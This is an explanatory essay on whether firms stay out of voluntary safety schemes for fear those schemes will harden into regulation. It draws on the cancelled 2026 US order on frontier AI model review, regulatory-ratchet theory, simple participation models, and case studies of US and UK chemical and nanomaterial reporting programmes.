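# Does fear of later regulation keep firms out of voluntary AI safety schemes?

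## What a regulatory ratchet is and why it might deter volunteers

On 21 May 2026 the White House called off the signing of an executive order that would have created a voluntary scheme for AI companies to show the US government their most advanced models before release. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) trace the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, who reportedly warned that voluntary review could become a licensing regime.

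Governments often ask firms to voluntarily report on their products, test them or open them to inspection, and some of these voluntary schemes have later become law. Makers of chemicals, cars and medicines, pipeline operators and airlines have all faced such requests. Firms that expect a scheme to become law may decline to join, and the government then loses the early information or safety work it wanted. The question is whether firms behave this way, and how much of their reluctance comes from fear of the later law rather than from cost, secrecy or lack of interest.

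A *voluntary scheme* is an arrangement in which firms may report, test or accept inspection, with no legal penalty for staying out. A scheme still counts as voluntary even if officials press firms hard to join, or if joining takes a lot of money and time. *Hardening* is the change of a voluntary scheme, or of what it asks for, into a legal duty. A *regulatory ratchet* is the tendency of obligations to tighten over time and rarely loosen, so that each voluntary step becomes the next minimum requirement. A *regulatory threat* is the prospect that government will impose rules if firms do not act on their own. A firm that believes in the ratchet worries that doing more now will bring rules, while a firm that takes the threat seriously worries that doing too little will bring them.

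### Where the idea comes from

The usual source for the ratchet image is Bardach and Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of why American regulation so often seemed unreasonable to the people under it. They compared the political forces around regulation to a toothed wheel that can turn towards greater strictness and then locks, slipping back only "an occasional notch or two" when opposition is intense. Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, looked for the effect in the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of US agency rules in force. The Code grew from just under 60,000 pages in 1970 to 134,723 in 1998, and a later count in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* exceeds 175,000. Ruhl and Salzman admit that pages are a crude measure, since rules differ so much in length.

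Their explanation is largely that rules are hard to repeal. The few people who gain from a rule defend it, while the many who would gain from its removal are scattered. Agency heads earn little credit for cutting rules, and courts require them to justify dropping one. An official in California's food and drug division told Bardach and Kagan about an attempt to trim the rules on canning low-acid food, some of which dated from 1925. After three years of argument among experts, industry, lawyers and health groups, the agency had made little progress, and the official said that staff now almost tried to avoid changing standards. Lee (2019) adds in *The Regulatory Ratchet* that a rule's side effects produce new complaints, which officials tend to answer with another rule.

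Bardach and Kagan also help to explain why a firm that already does the safety work might dread a rule requiring it. A uniform rule has to cover workplaces that differ. An early example in *Going by the Book* is the safety director of an aluminium company that had, by all accounts, an aggressive safety programme. Federal inspectors wanted rear exits in ten small lunchrooms at one of its smelters, at $6,000 each, to protect against a fire that the director thought less likely than an earthquake. Bardach and Kagan wrote that the agency would probably reply that, with almost five million workplaces to cover, it could not write a rule to fit each one. They thought both sides were right. If a voluntary scheme becomes mandatory, then, a firm can lose the freedom to do the job in its own way, even if the total effort stays the same.

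Governments do sometimes loosen rules. Congress deregulated the airlines and abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, although by Ruhl and Salzman's account the Reagan administration ended only four regulatory programmes in two terms. Bagley and Revesz (2006) find little support for the common claim that agencies are biased towards regulating. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* includes the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a ratchet must follow if accidents tighten the rules and quiet years never relax them, along with a short reply that the logic is sound but the description of real life is false. In AI, Trump rescinded President Biden's order on the first day of his second term, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That order had called on developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with possible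 military uses. Presidential orders are easier to undo than statutes, so a ratchet in AI may depend a good deal on whether Congress acts.

Economists use the same word for a different mechanism. In the Soviet Union, a factory manager who met the output target earned a bonus, worth 40 to 60 per cent of a month's salary according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, and a larger one for beating it. Planners then based the next target on the higher output. Suppose a factory with a target of 100 tonnes could make 120. A manager who makes all 120 collects a large bonus once, then faces a target near 120, with no slack for a broken machine or a late delivery. A manager who makes 102 collects a smaller bonus but keeps the slack by concealing how much the factory can make. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) formally models an enterprise that weighs today's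 reward against harder targets later. In a university lecture on planned economies, Grigoriadis cites Joseph Berliner's 1952 work for the point that managers knew anything they revealed about their capacity would affect later plans.

In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton modelled the Soviet bonus system and found that the ratchet does not always make holding back output a manager's best choice, though the best output level is typically below full capacity. Economists also disagreed about whether Soviet planners raised targets in response to performance. David Granick argued from statistics in 1980 that they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies to Granick with East German data in which planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance.

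If rules pile up whatever any single firm does, as in the political ratchet, a firm can't avoid them by staying out of a voluntary scheme. In the planners' ratchet, a Soviet factory's good performance raised its own target, so the factory could keep the target down by hiding that performance. Fear of later regulation is therefore a reason to refuse only to the extent that joining brings the rules sooner or makes them more burdensome.

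### Three ways a scheme can harden

The simplest regulatory ratchet turns a voluntary duty into a legal one, so that firms that tested and reported by choice now have to. Sacks reportedly feared that a future administration would make the voluntary procedure mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Drafters can try to calm this fear with a *no-mandate clause*, which says that a scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The cancelled order had one. Such a clause limits the officials who run the scheme, but it cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a later president from signing a different order. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, concede that a voluntary programme can become a template for a compulsory one.

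When that happens, the duty falls on every firm, including those that stayed out, and early joiners may profit because their rivals have to catch up. Established firms have sometimes wanted regulation for this reason. Bardach and Kagan describe industries in which larger firms sought government inspection to discipline competitors whose unsafe products were weakening consumer confidence.

A scheme's data can also help officials write a law stricter than the scheme itself, because test results and incident reports show them which hazards exist and how cheaply firms can reduce them. This is the closest parallel to the Soviet factory. A firm that worries about this may stay out, or it may join and report as little as it can. Governments can respond with a *use limit*, a legal promise not to use voluntarily given information for stated purposes, such as penalties or new rules. But a limit on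 using the information for new rules may stop officials from using just what they would need to write a good one. A *safe harbour* instead protects firms that meet stated conditions from a penalty or from liability.

Finally, a company's own promise can become enforceable against it. After a firm publishes a pledge, a legislature may require firms to keep their published pledges, or a consumer protection agency may treat a broken one as deception. AI companies usually make such promises in a *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Only firms that promised something face this risk, and it is greatest for those that promised most, so a wary firm may well sign up but keep its wording vague.

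The reason for vague wording in a pledge can be hard to establish. In July 2023, seven AI companies pledged to the White House, among other things, that they would release model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the pledge gives no detail on how the companies would decide this, and connect the gap to a disagreement among the companies about whether to let users download their models freely. Fear of enforcement may have played no part.

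### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that firms that expect regulation will stay out of voluntary schemes, or join in name and do the minimum, because joining brings regulation closer. Firms that take part help build what a mandate would need, such as officials who know how to run the tests and a settled definition of which products are covered. They also show that compliance is feasible, which takes away one of the industry's better arguments against mandatory rules.

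The opposite prediction is that firms expecting regulation will join a voluntary scheme, because a scheme that works may prevent the regulation. Legislators have less reason to act on a problem that industry appears to be handling. A government can strengthen firms' motive to join with a *backstop rule*, a mandate announced in advance that applies if the voluntary scheme falls short or a firm stays out. A milder version of the prediction is that firms will join because regulation is coming anyway and early cooperation leads to better rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue along these lines that, without an orderly process, a serious AI-enabled cyberattack would push the White House into hasty and excessive measures, so opponents of the May order were in effect choosing worse regulation later.

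Ee and O'Brien left open whether the 2023 pledges would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". People who want binding rules have as much reason to fear that such pledges will prevent regulation as Sacks had to fear that they would lead to it.

Both predictions can start from the same belief that a law is likely. They differ on how joining affects the chance of that law and its contents. In an industry of thousands, one participant changes almost nothing, and a firm may hope that others will join and head off the law for everybody. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so each one's choice can make some difference either way. These companies do not all agree. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the cancelled order, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, both developing advanced models, lobbied against it.

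Low turnout alone does not show that fear of later regulation deters firms, because joining has drawbacks unrelated to it. Under the cancelled order, for example, a company could have given officials up to 90 days with a model before release, and would then have shipped later than a rival that stayed out. Evidence of deterrence has to link a firm's reluctance to what it expected the government to do next. A drop in participation when a mandate became more likely would count, as would a rise after a government adopted a use limit. High turnout is also ambiguous, because firms may join to please officials or customers and then contribute very little.

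### Frontier AI companies and the schemes open to them

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models available at a given time, and the few companies that build them. In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection promised the Biden administration, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company probe their models for dangerous behaviour, to share safety practices with one another and to publish more about what their models can and cannot do. A number of companies also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test their models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the White House released a new version of the order it had shelved in May, under which companies may give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive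 order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). These arrangements carry different risks for companies, because a pledge can become an enforceable promise, a testing agreement can become a testing requirement, and officials can use what they learn from a model before its release to write a stricter law.

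## How a firm decides whether to join

A single comparison covers both predictions. A firm that joins a voluntary scheme gets some benefit, b, and bears some cost, c. It may also face a mandate later, whether or not it joins. Let p1 be the chance of a mandate, as the firm sees it, if it joins, and p0 the chance if it stays out. Let M1 be the cost of that mandate to the firm if it joined, and M0 the cost if it did not. Joining is then worth b − c − p1·M1 to the firm, and staying out is worth −p0·M0. The firm joins if

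b − c > p1·M1 − p0·M0

The left side is what the firm gains from the scheme itself, and the right side is how much joining raises its expected cost of regulation. Suppose the scheme itself is worth $1 million to the firm (b − c = 1) and a mandate would cost it $20 million if it stayed out (M0 = 20).

| What the firm expects | p0 | p1 | M1 | Expected cost that joining adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
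| Joining changes nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | Joins |
| Joining makes a mandate likelier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 | 2 | Refuses |
| Joining makes a mandate less likely | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | −4 | Joins |
| A head start makes the mandate cheaper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | −2 | Joins |
| Its data help officials write a costlier mandate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 2 | Refuses |

In the top row, the firm sees a 50% chance of a mandate that would cost it twenty times what the scheme is worth to it. It still joins, because it would face the same risk if it stayed out. Expecting a mandate deters a firm only if the firm believes that joining would make the mandate more likely or more costly.

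A firm may refuse to join even if it thinks joining would raise the chance of a mandate only slightly. If the mandate would cost 20 whether or not the firm joins, the firm refuses once it thinks joining adds more than five percentage points to the chance. If the mandate would cost 100, the threshold is one point. A lower cost can also offset a higher chance. If joining raised the chance from 0.5 to 0.6 but a head start cut the cost from 20 to 16, the expected cost of regulation would fall from 10 to 9.6 and the firm would join.

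The benefits and drawbacks of a scheme have little to do with later law. Delmas and Terlaak (2001), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, write that firms can use agreements with regulators to lighten their regulatory burden, build new skills before competitors do and show customers that they behave responsibly. Governments can choose whether to add to these gains. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) promise that one of its voluntary schemes would be "enforcement neutral", so that joiners got no relief from inspection and other companies got no extra scrutiny. In its later Performance Track scheme, the agency offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. A firm has to weigh such rewards against the staff time, delay and loss of secrecy that joining involves.

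### Hiding ability from a regulator who cannot promise

In the last row of the table, the firm has the same reason as the Soviet factory manager to hide what it can do. In Weitzman's model, the enterprise knows in advance how the planner will adjust its target and can plan its output over several periods. Regulators seldom commit to such a rule. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983 report; journal article 1985) studied a planner who makes no promise about future terms.

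Their model has two periods, and only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner offers a payment scheme, sees how much the firm produces, and then offers a new scheme for the second period. Because paying firms has a social cost, the planner sets terms that leave a low-productivity firm with no profit. A high-productivity firm makes a profit on the same terms because the same output costs it less, but it loses that profit once the planner learns its productivity. It therefore weighs the cost of producing like a low-productivity firm now against the profit it would keep later.

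In their worked example, a firm's cost rises with the square of its output and falls in proportion to its productivity. Suppose the strong firm is twice as productive as the weak one and the planner pays a bonus of 1 per unit. The strong firm's most profitable output is 2 units. If it poses as weak, it makes 1 unit and gives up 0.25 in first-period profit. If the planner then believes it is weak, it earns 0.5 in the second period, compared with nothing if the planner knows it is strong. So it is sure to reveal its strength only if it values a dollar of later profit at fifty cents or less today. A firm that cares more about the future hides its strength some or all of the time.

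Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a similar relationship, in which the regulator revises the terms after seeing a firm's cost or profit and the firm can quit. They found that firms of different ability tend to perform alike in the first period, so the regulator learns little.

In a voluntary scheme, this incentive affects what a firm discloses after it joins. Suppose the mandate would cost the firm 24 after full disclosure but 20 after a thin report. The thin report would still earn the firm goodwill worth 0.4, net of the effort of writing it. Full disclosure adds 2 to the firm's expected costs and is worth only 1, so the firm submits the thin report. Officials would then see high membership but learn very little. A developer with cheap, effective safety tests might send them much the same document as a developer with none.

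Competition may limit the ratchet effect. In laboratory experiments by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*), the effect nearly vanished once they introduced competition.

Freixas and colleagues note that a planner always does at least as well by committing in advance to how the terms will change. They suggest several reasons why planners rarely do so. The promise may not be credible, because the planner can alter the scheme at will and a successor may not feel bound by it. It is also expensive to write a promise that covers everything the planner might later learn. They expected the same problem in pollution control, citing Yao's work on car makers. In Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), firms also choose their innovation strategically when the regulator cannot commit to a standard.

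A use limit is an attempt at such a commitment, and it raises the same doubts. A firm has to consider whether the next administration will keep the promise, so a promise in a statute should reassure it more than one in an agency's letter.

### Joining to prevent a law or to soften it

Joining makes a mandate less likely only if officials are willing to accept the voluntary effort instead. Segerson and Miceli modelled this bargain in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and in a better-known companion article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the 1997 paper, a legislature imposes pollution controls with some probability, but the regulator and the polluter can first agree on a voluntary level of control that takes the law's place. With only one firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm escapes the risk of a law and keeps more freedom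 over how to cut pollution, and the regulator saves on administration.

A firm will concede more when a mandate is likelier or would cost it more. If an agreement rules out the mandate, p1 is zero. A firm facing a 0.5 chance of a mandate costing 20 will then accept any agreement with a net cost below 10. If the chance is only 0.1, the net cost must be below 2. Segerson and Miceli find that a likelier law generally produces a cleaner agreement. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but it may not. Segerson (2018) reports in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

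The bargain is weaker if the regulator cannot stop the law from passing. An agency that tests AI models does not have that power, so p1, the chance of later regulation for a company that joins its scheme, stays above zero.

Firms can also lobby to make a law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the chance of a law as the result of a lobbying contest. A company that expects to win such a contest has less reason to join a voluntary scheme for protection, and it may stay out because it does not expect a law. An observer could easily mistake its decision for fear of regulation.

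A firm that moves early may also get a less strict law. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell model two firms that sell products of different quality, such as a cleaner and a dirtier one, while the government prepares a minimum standard. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, such a standard normally leads both firms to raise quality and cut prices, so customers gain and the industry's profits fall.

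If the better firm can commit to a level of quality before the government writes the rule, the government has to take that level as given. It then does best to set a weaker standard, and society as a whole ends up worse off. This is the table's fourth row, with M1 below M0, but here the firm saves money because the rule is weaker, whereas a firm that had simply learned to comply early would save money under a rule of any strength. High participation in a scheme can therefore be a bad sign for the public if the firms that join are weakening the later law by doing so.

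### Firms that want the mandate

Some firms would gain from a mandate because it would cost their rivals more. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, works out when such a firm would go beyond the current rules to bring on stricter ones. In the model, two firms can use a cheap, dirty method or an expensive, clean one, and one of them is better at the clean method. Both firms know the cost of clean production, but the government does not, and it suspects that the cost is too high to justify a rule. The efficient firm then adopts the clean method voluntarily. If this would have been unprofitable at a high cost, the government can conclude that the cost is low, and it makes the clean method compulsory.

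A rule that raises an efficient firm's costs can still increase its profit if it raises a rival's costs more. Suppose the rule adds 0.125 to the efficient firm's cost per unit and 0.375 to its rival's, in a market where the price was 0.33. Under Denicolò's formulas for two firms that compete on quantity, the price rises to 0.50, the efficient firm's profit grows by about 27 per cent, and its rival's falls by about 86 per cent.

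The belief that joining a voluntary scheme makes a mandate more likely keeps some firms out, but it gives a firm that would gain from the mandate a reason to join. If the mandate would be worth 5 to the firm and joining raises its chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected gain is 0.5. The firm would then join even if the scheme itself left it worse off, as long as the loss was less than 0.5.

Denicolò admits that the conditions are restrictive. The efficient firm must gain from the rule even though its own costs rise, and must care enough about later profits. The government must be doubtful enough not to regulate without the signal, but willing to regulate once convinced. If later profits matter a great deal, even a firm with high costs may adopt the clean method to mislead the government, which may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

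One of Denicolò's real cases is Arco, a large oil company that developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s. It asked California's air regulator to base its 1996 performance standards on that petrol, while the industry association strongly opposed the new rules. Another is DuPont, which held patents on the substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It broke with other producers of the chemicals and lobbied for tighter controls. Such lobbying records are useful evidence about motive, because a firm that joins a scheme to head off a law has no reason to campaign for one.

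### Six firms or three thousand

If a government threatens a whole industry with regulation, a firm can hope that others will do enough to prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, begin with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit unless the firms reach that total voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 units and earn $64. If both join the voluntary scheme, each cuts to 8, pays no tax and earns $96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other keeps emitting 10 and earns $100. Each firm would prefer that only the other joined, but a firm that expects the other to stay out still does better by joining, because it earns $84 instead of $64. So one firm joins, the other free rides and neither pays the tax.

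A stricter target makes this outcome less secure. If the firms must cut emissions to 12 units, a lone participant earns $36, the same as under the tax, so it is also stable for neither firm to join.

Dawson and Segerson also prove that, in an industry of any size, a successful scheme is stable only with the smallest group of participants that still prefers the scheme to the tax, because any member of a larger group could leave without bringing on the tax. With the profits of the two-firm example and a target averaging 8 units per firm, at least a third of the industry has to join, which means two firms out of six or 1,000 out of 3,000. In the model, the tax would follow if any one of those 1,000 left, but in practice no firm could know that it was one of exactly 1,000, and each would expect nobody to notice its absence. A European Environment Agency survey that Dawson and Segerson cite found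 a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms when trade associations made the agreements.

The six companies in this example can see who has joined, but they may have trouble getting started. A company that joined alone would have to cut 12 units when it emits only 10, so none will join unless at least one other does.

The number of firms affects the fear of a mandate as well as the hope of preventing one. Suppose full participation would raise the chance of a mandate by 36 percentage points, each firm that joins adds an equal share, and the firm's other figures are as in the table. With six firms, each would add six points by joining. That raises its expected cost by 1.2, which is more than the scheme's value of 1, so it refuses. With 3,000 firms, each adds about a hundredth of a point, and the expected cost of 0.0024 is too small to matter. All of them join, and each ends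 up with an extra expected cost of 7.2 for a scheme worth 1.

Treating every firm as adding equally to the chance of a law is a simplification, since the firms that first make a scheme workable probably add more than the last one to sign. Even so, if the fear of triggering a law deters any firms, it should be easier to find among about six frontier AI companies than among thousands of chemical makers. A firm in a very large industry is more likely to refuse because of cost, lack of interest or worry about what officials might do with its own data.

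Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the one with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. In a small AI industry, one hostile company could have similar power over terms that five others would have accepted.

### Evidence that could reveal deterrence

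The most direct evidence is the reasons firms give in consultations, surveys or private remarks that later come out, but firms can easily misrepresent their reasons. A company that dislikes a scheme for its cost has a reason to warn that it will turn into licensing, since that argument may win allies who don't care about the company's costs. Few companies will admit that their test results are embarrassing. A firm's stated reasons are stronger evidence if it gave them before deciding and named the protection that would persuade it to join. Sacks's reported warning about the May order is weak evidence by this standard, since he was a former official and not a company deciding whether to take part.

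A second kind of evidence is which firms stay out. If fear of later rules is the reason, they should be the firms with the most to lose from a mandate or the most to reveal, after controlling for size and cost. If they are mostly small firms with little at stake, the paperwork is a better explanation.

Ambec and Coria (2020), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, compare taxed and untaxed boilers in Sweden. The country began to tax nitrogen oxide emissions from large boilers in 1992, while regional authorities set emission limits for individual boilers. Owners of taxed boilers cut emissions until a further cut would cost more than the tax it saves, often going below the limit, and this shows officials how cheaply the boilers can run cleaner. Between 1980 and 2012, officials revised 60 per cent of the limits on taxed boilers and 41 per cent of those on untaxed ones. The difference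 remained after Ambec and Coria controlled for size, sector and region. Among taxed boilers, those that beat their limits by more than the median were more likely to have their limits revised.

These results support the suspicion that officials respond to what firms reveal. However, neither the tax nor emitting less than the limit had a clear effect on the size of the changes in limits, and officials loosened about a fifth of the taxed boilers' limits. The results do not show deterrence, because they do not show that any owner let a boiler pollute more to avoid a stricter limit.

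Changes in participation over time give the sharpest test, especially when a government adds or removes a use limit or a safe harbour and leaves the rest of the scheme alone. The cost of joining and the need to keep secrets from rivals would be the same before and after, so a jump in participation after a protection is added would suggest that fear of what officials might do had kept firms out. But governments often announce a new protection together with money or publicity, so researchers need a comparison group of firms that got the money or publicity without the protection. A protection that lapses on a fixed date gives a cleaner test, as long as firms did not expect it to be renewed.

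The effect of a more likely mandate is harder to interpret, because it discourages some firms from joining and encourages others. One firm's data would raise the cost of the mandate from 20 to 24. If the chance of a mandate is 0.2 whether or not the firm joins, joining adds 0.8 to its expected costs and it joins. If the chance is 0.5, joining adds 2 and it refuses. A firm whose head start would cut the cost to 16 becomes keener to join as the law becomes more likely. Once a law is certain, joining cannot bring it on, so firms that still stay out must be worried about its contents or have reasons unconnected with regulation.

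Fear of later rules may also keep members' reports short and vague. If it does, capable firms should write longer and more specific reports after a new use limit, even if no firm joins or leaves.

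## Chemicals: voluntary testing and nanomaterial reporting

By 1990 American companies were making or importing nearly 2,800 chemicals in amounts of at least a million pounds each a year, and the public could find little about the hazards of most of them. More than 90 per cent lacked some or all basic screening data, according to Environmental Defense Fund (2004), an American environmental group. In 1998 EPA, the Fund and the trade associations of the chemical and oil industries launched the High Production Volume Challenge to fill the gap. According to EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships*, a company that sponsored a chemical agreed to summarise existing data on its health and environmental effects and to run new tests where data were missing.

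EPA paired the Challenge with the threat of mandatory testing. *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000), an EPA public notice, presented the voluntary programme and possible test rules as parts of one initiative. The tests that EPA later required by rule, such as those for repeated-dose toxicity, reproduction and genetic damage, were essentially those that a sponsor would have run anyway. A company that declined could therefore delay the cost and the disclosure, but it could not expect to escape them if EPA carried out the threat. In terms of the joining inequality, sponsoring added almost nothing to the expected cost of regulation.

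By January 2004 companies had sponsored 1,916 of the 2,782 chemicals on the original list, or 69 per cent, and another 154 were exempt. By June 2007 EPA counted more than 2,200 sponsored chemicals, about 1,400 directly through the Challenge and the rest through international programmes.

The backstop worked slowly. EPA's first proposed test rule covered only 37 chemicals. According to EPA's summary of the comments, the Fund complained that this was 5 per cent of the chemicals then without a sponsor, which implies about 740 unsponsored chemicals. The final rule, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006), covered 17. *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2011) added 15 more, and the last 45 were still only proposed when Denison and Tracy (2012) wrote in support of acting on them.

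One reason for the delay is that EPA had to make specific findings about risk or exposure before it could order tests. It could do so for only 23 of the final 45 chemicals. For the others, it proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it before putting a chemical to a significant new use.

In 1999, a company could have guessed correctly that EPA would take a decade to reach its chemical, yet companies sponsored most chemicals anyway. The threat of a mandate may have persuaded them even though it was slow, but they had other reasons to take part. Industry associations had helped to launch the scheme, and sponsors could limit the cost of new tests by reusing old data and grouping similar chemicals. The Challenge is good evidence that companies will sometimes volunteer despite an announced mandate, but weaker evidence that the mandate made them volunteer.

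### Members who did no better

Some sponsors fell behind on their promises. EPA's November 2004 status report on the Challenge included a six-page list of overdue test plans. But each sponsor had promised particular data on a named chemical, so EPA and the public could at least see who was late.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, gave outsiders much less to check. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry hoped to recover public trust and prevent stricter laws. To belong to the association, companies had to sign up to codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. In its first decade, the programme did not require independent audits, and members that fell short of the codes faced little risk of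 a penalty.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, tested whether members improved faster than non-members. Using the Toxics Release Inventory, the public record of factory emissions, they tracked each plant's toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 relative to what would be expected for its size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

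This is what one would expect if companies that fear regulation join in name and do the minimum. However, a company that was not thinking about later regulation could free-ride on the industry's reputation in the same way. The inventory also published the emissions of both members and non-members, so companies outside Responsible Care were under pressure to improve too.

### The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program

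Nanoscale materials consist of particles about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals law, requires a company to notify EPA before it makes a new chemical. In 2008 EPA decided that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on its list was not new. A company could therefore sell nanoscale titanium dioxide without telling EPA, as GAO (2010), the audit office of the US Congress, explained. Carbon nanotubes did count as new, because their atoms are arranged differently from those of the forms of carbon on the list.

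EPA turned to a voluntary programme to find out which nanomaterials were on the market. In 2005 a working group drawn from its advisory committee, with members from several sectors, proposed a short programme with a sign-up period of 6 to 12 months, with EPA drafting compulsory reporting rules at the same time as a backstop. Denison (2007), in *Comments on EPA's "Concept Paper for the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program"*, objected that the agency had since dropped both the deadlines and the rules. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, had sat on the working group and supported a voluntary programme on those conditions. Without them, he argued, companies would "hang back and wait to see who will go first", because volunteers would come under more scrutiny than other companies.

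EPA launched the programme in January 2008 without the backstop. In the basic tier, it invited companies to submit, within six months, whatever information they already had about their materials. In the in-depth tier, companies would sponsor new tests on representative materials. EPA staff wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

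By the July deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) lists 29 participants and 123 materials as of December 2008, with seven more companies promising to submit. Only four companies had joined the in-depth tier, all offering carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle. Very few basic submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment.

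EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. It compared their submissions with a trade catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products, neither of which was built for this purpose. The catalogue included foreign suppliers. It also did not separate commercial materials from research ones, so EPA made a rough correction by treating a chemical as commercial only if it appeared in at least five forms. The gap was smaller when EPA counted the underlying chemicals instead of each separate form. Companies had reported 28 of the 91 chemicals probably on sale in nanoscale form, and for 13 of those 28 they described only research and development.

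In the same report, EPA said it would consider ordering tests because so few companies had joined the in-depth tier. It also said it would consider compulsory reporting. EPA proposed a reporting rule in April 2015 and finished it in January 2017, nine years after the voluntary scheme launched. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires one report on each form of a material, covering its identity, the quantity made, the production method, exposure and any existing health data. Companies must report a new form 135 days before they start making it. The rule requires no new tests and exempts companies with sales below $11 million a year. EPA estimated that the rule would cost industry about $28 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that.

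EPA made reporting mandatory largely because so few companies had volunteered, whereas in the ratchet story companies bring a mandate on themselves by volunteering. The companies that did take part also contributed to the mandate, since EPA said their submissions had shown it how to structure any rules it might need. But the 2017 rule excused them from reporting the same information twice, so it cost them slightly less than it cost companies that had stayed out.

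In 2007 Denison cited a compilation with more than 700 company entries, so one company's refusal would have made little difference to whether EPA wrote a rule.

### Britain, France and other countries

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) opened a similar two-year voluntary scheme in September 2006. Defra said the scheme would build evidence for a better-informed debate about "the nature of appropriate controls", so companies knew that their data might shape regulation. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) advised the government to make the scheme compulsory without delay if few companies took part.

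Defra had only six submissions by April 2007, nine by that autumn and still nine in May 2008. By the end of 2008 it had eleven, two of them from universities. The UK trade department estimated that 372 organisations worked in micro- and nanomanufacturing, although many of them may have had nothing to report. According to Denison, the government was already anticipating "compulsory measures" by mid-2007. Firms did not visibly rush to join or pull back in response, but with so few submissions either reaction would have been hard to detect.

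Since 2013, France has required companies and laboratories that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare it annually. Several hundred did so in the first year. The French register also covers distributors, so the figures are not strictly comparable with the British ones, but they suggest that many European companies had something to report and were able to report it once the law required them to.

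Other governments had mixed results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collected officials' views on how well their information-gathering surveys had worked (OECD 2011). A "very low" response rate meant under 20 per cent, "low" meant under 40 per cent and "very high" meant over 80 per cent.

| Country | Response | Officials' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Very low | Reporting was voluntary |
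| United Kingdom | Very low | Confidentiality and a complex form |
| Australia | Very low | Bad timing, voluntary reporting and the data requested |
| Ireland | Low | Companies regarded the requested data as confidential |
| Germany | Low | Reporting was voluntary and anonymous |
| Japan (economy ministry) | Very high | Officials consulted companies while drafting the survey |
| Czech Republic | Very high | Companies had a duty to deal with health authorities |

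The low response in Australia became a major consideration in proposals for regulatory reform there, as it did in the United States.

### Reasons for staying out

The explanations in the table come from officials, who may find it easier to blame a form than a lack of trust. A few sources give the companies' views more directly. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that when Defra asked British industry for its views, companies were unsure what the scheme covered and worried about resources and confidentiality. Fear of later rules was not among the concerns it reported.

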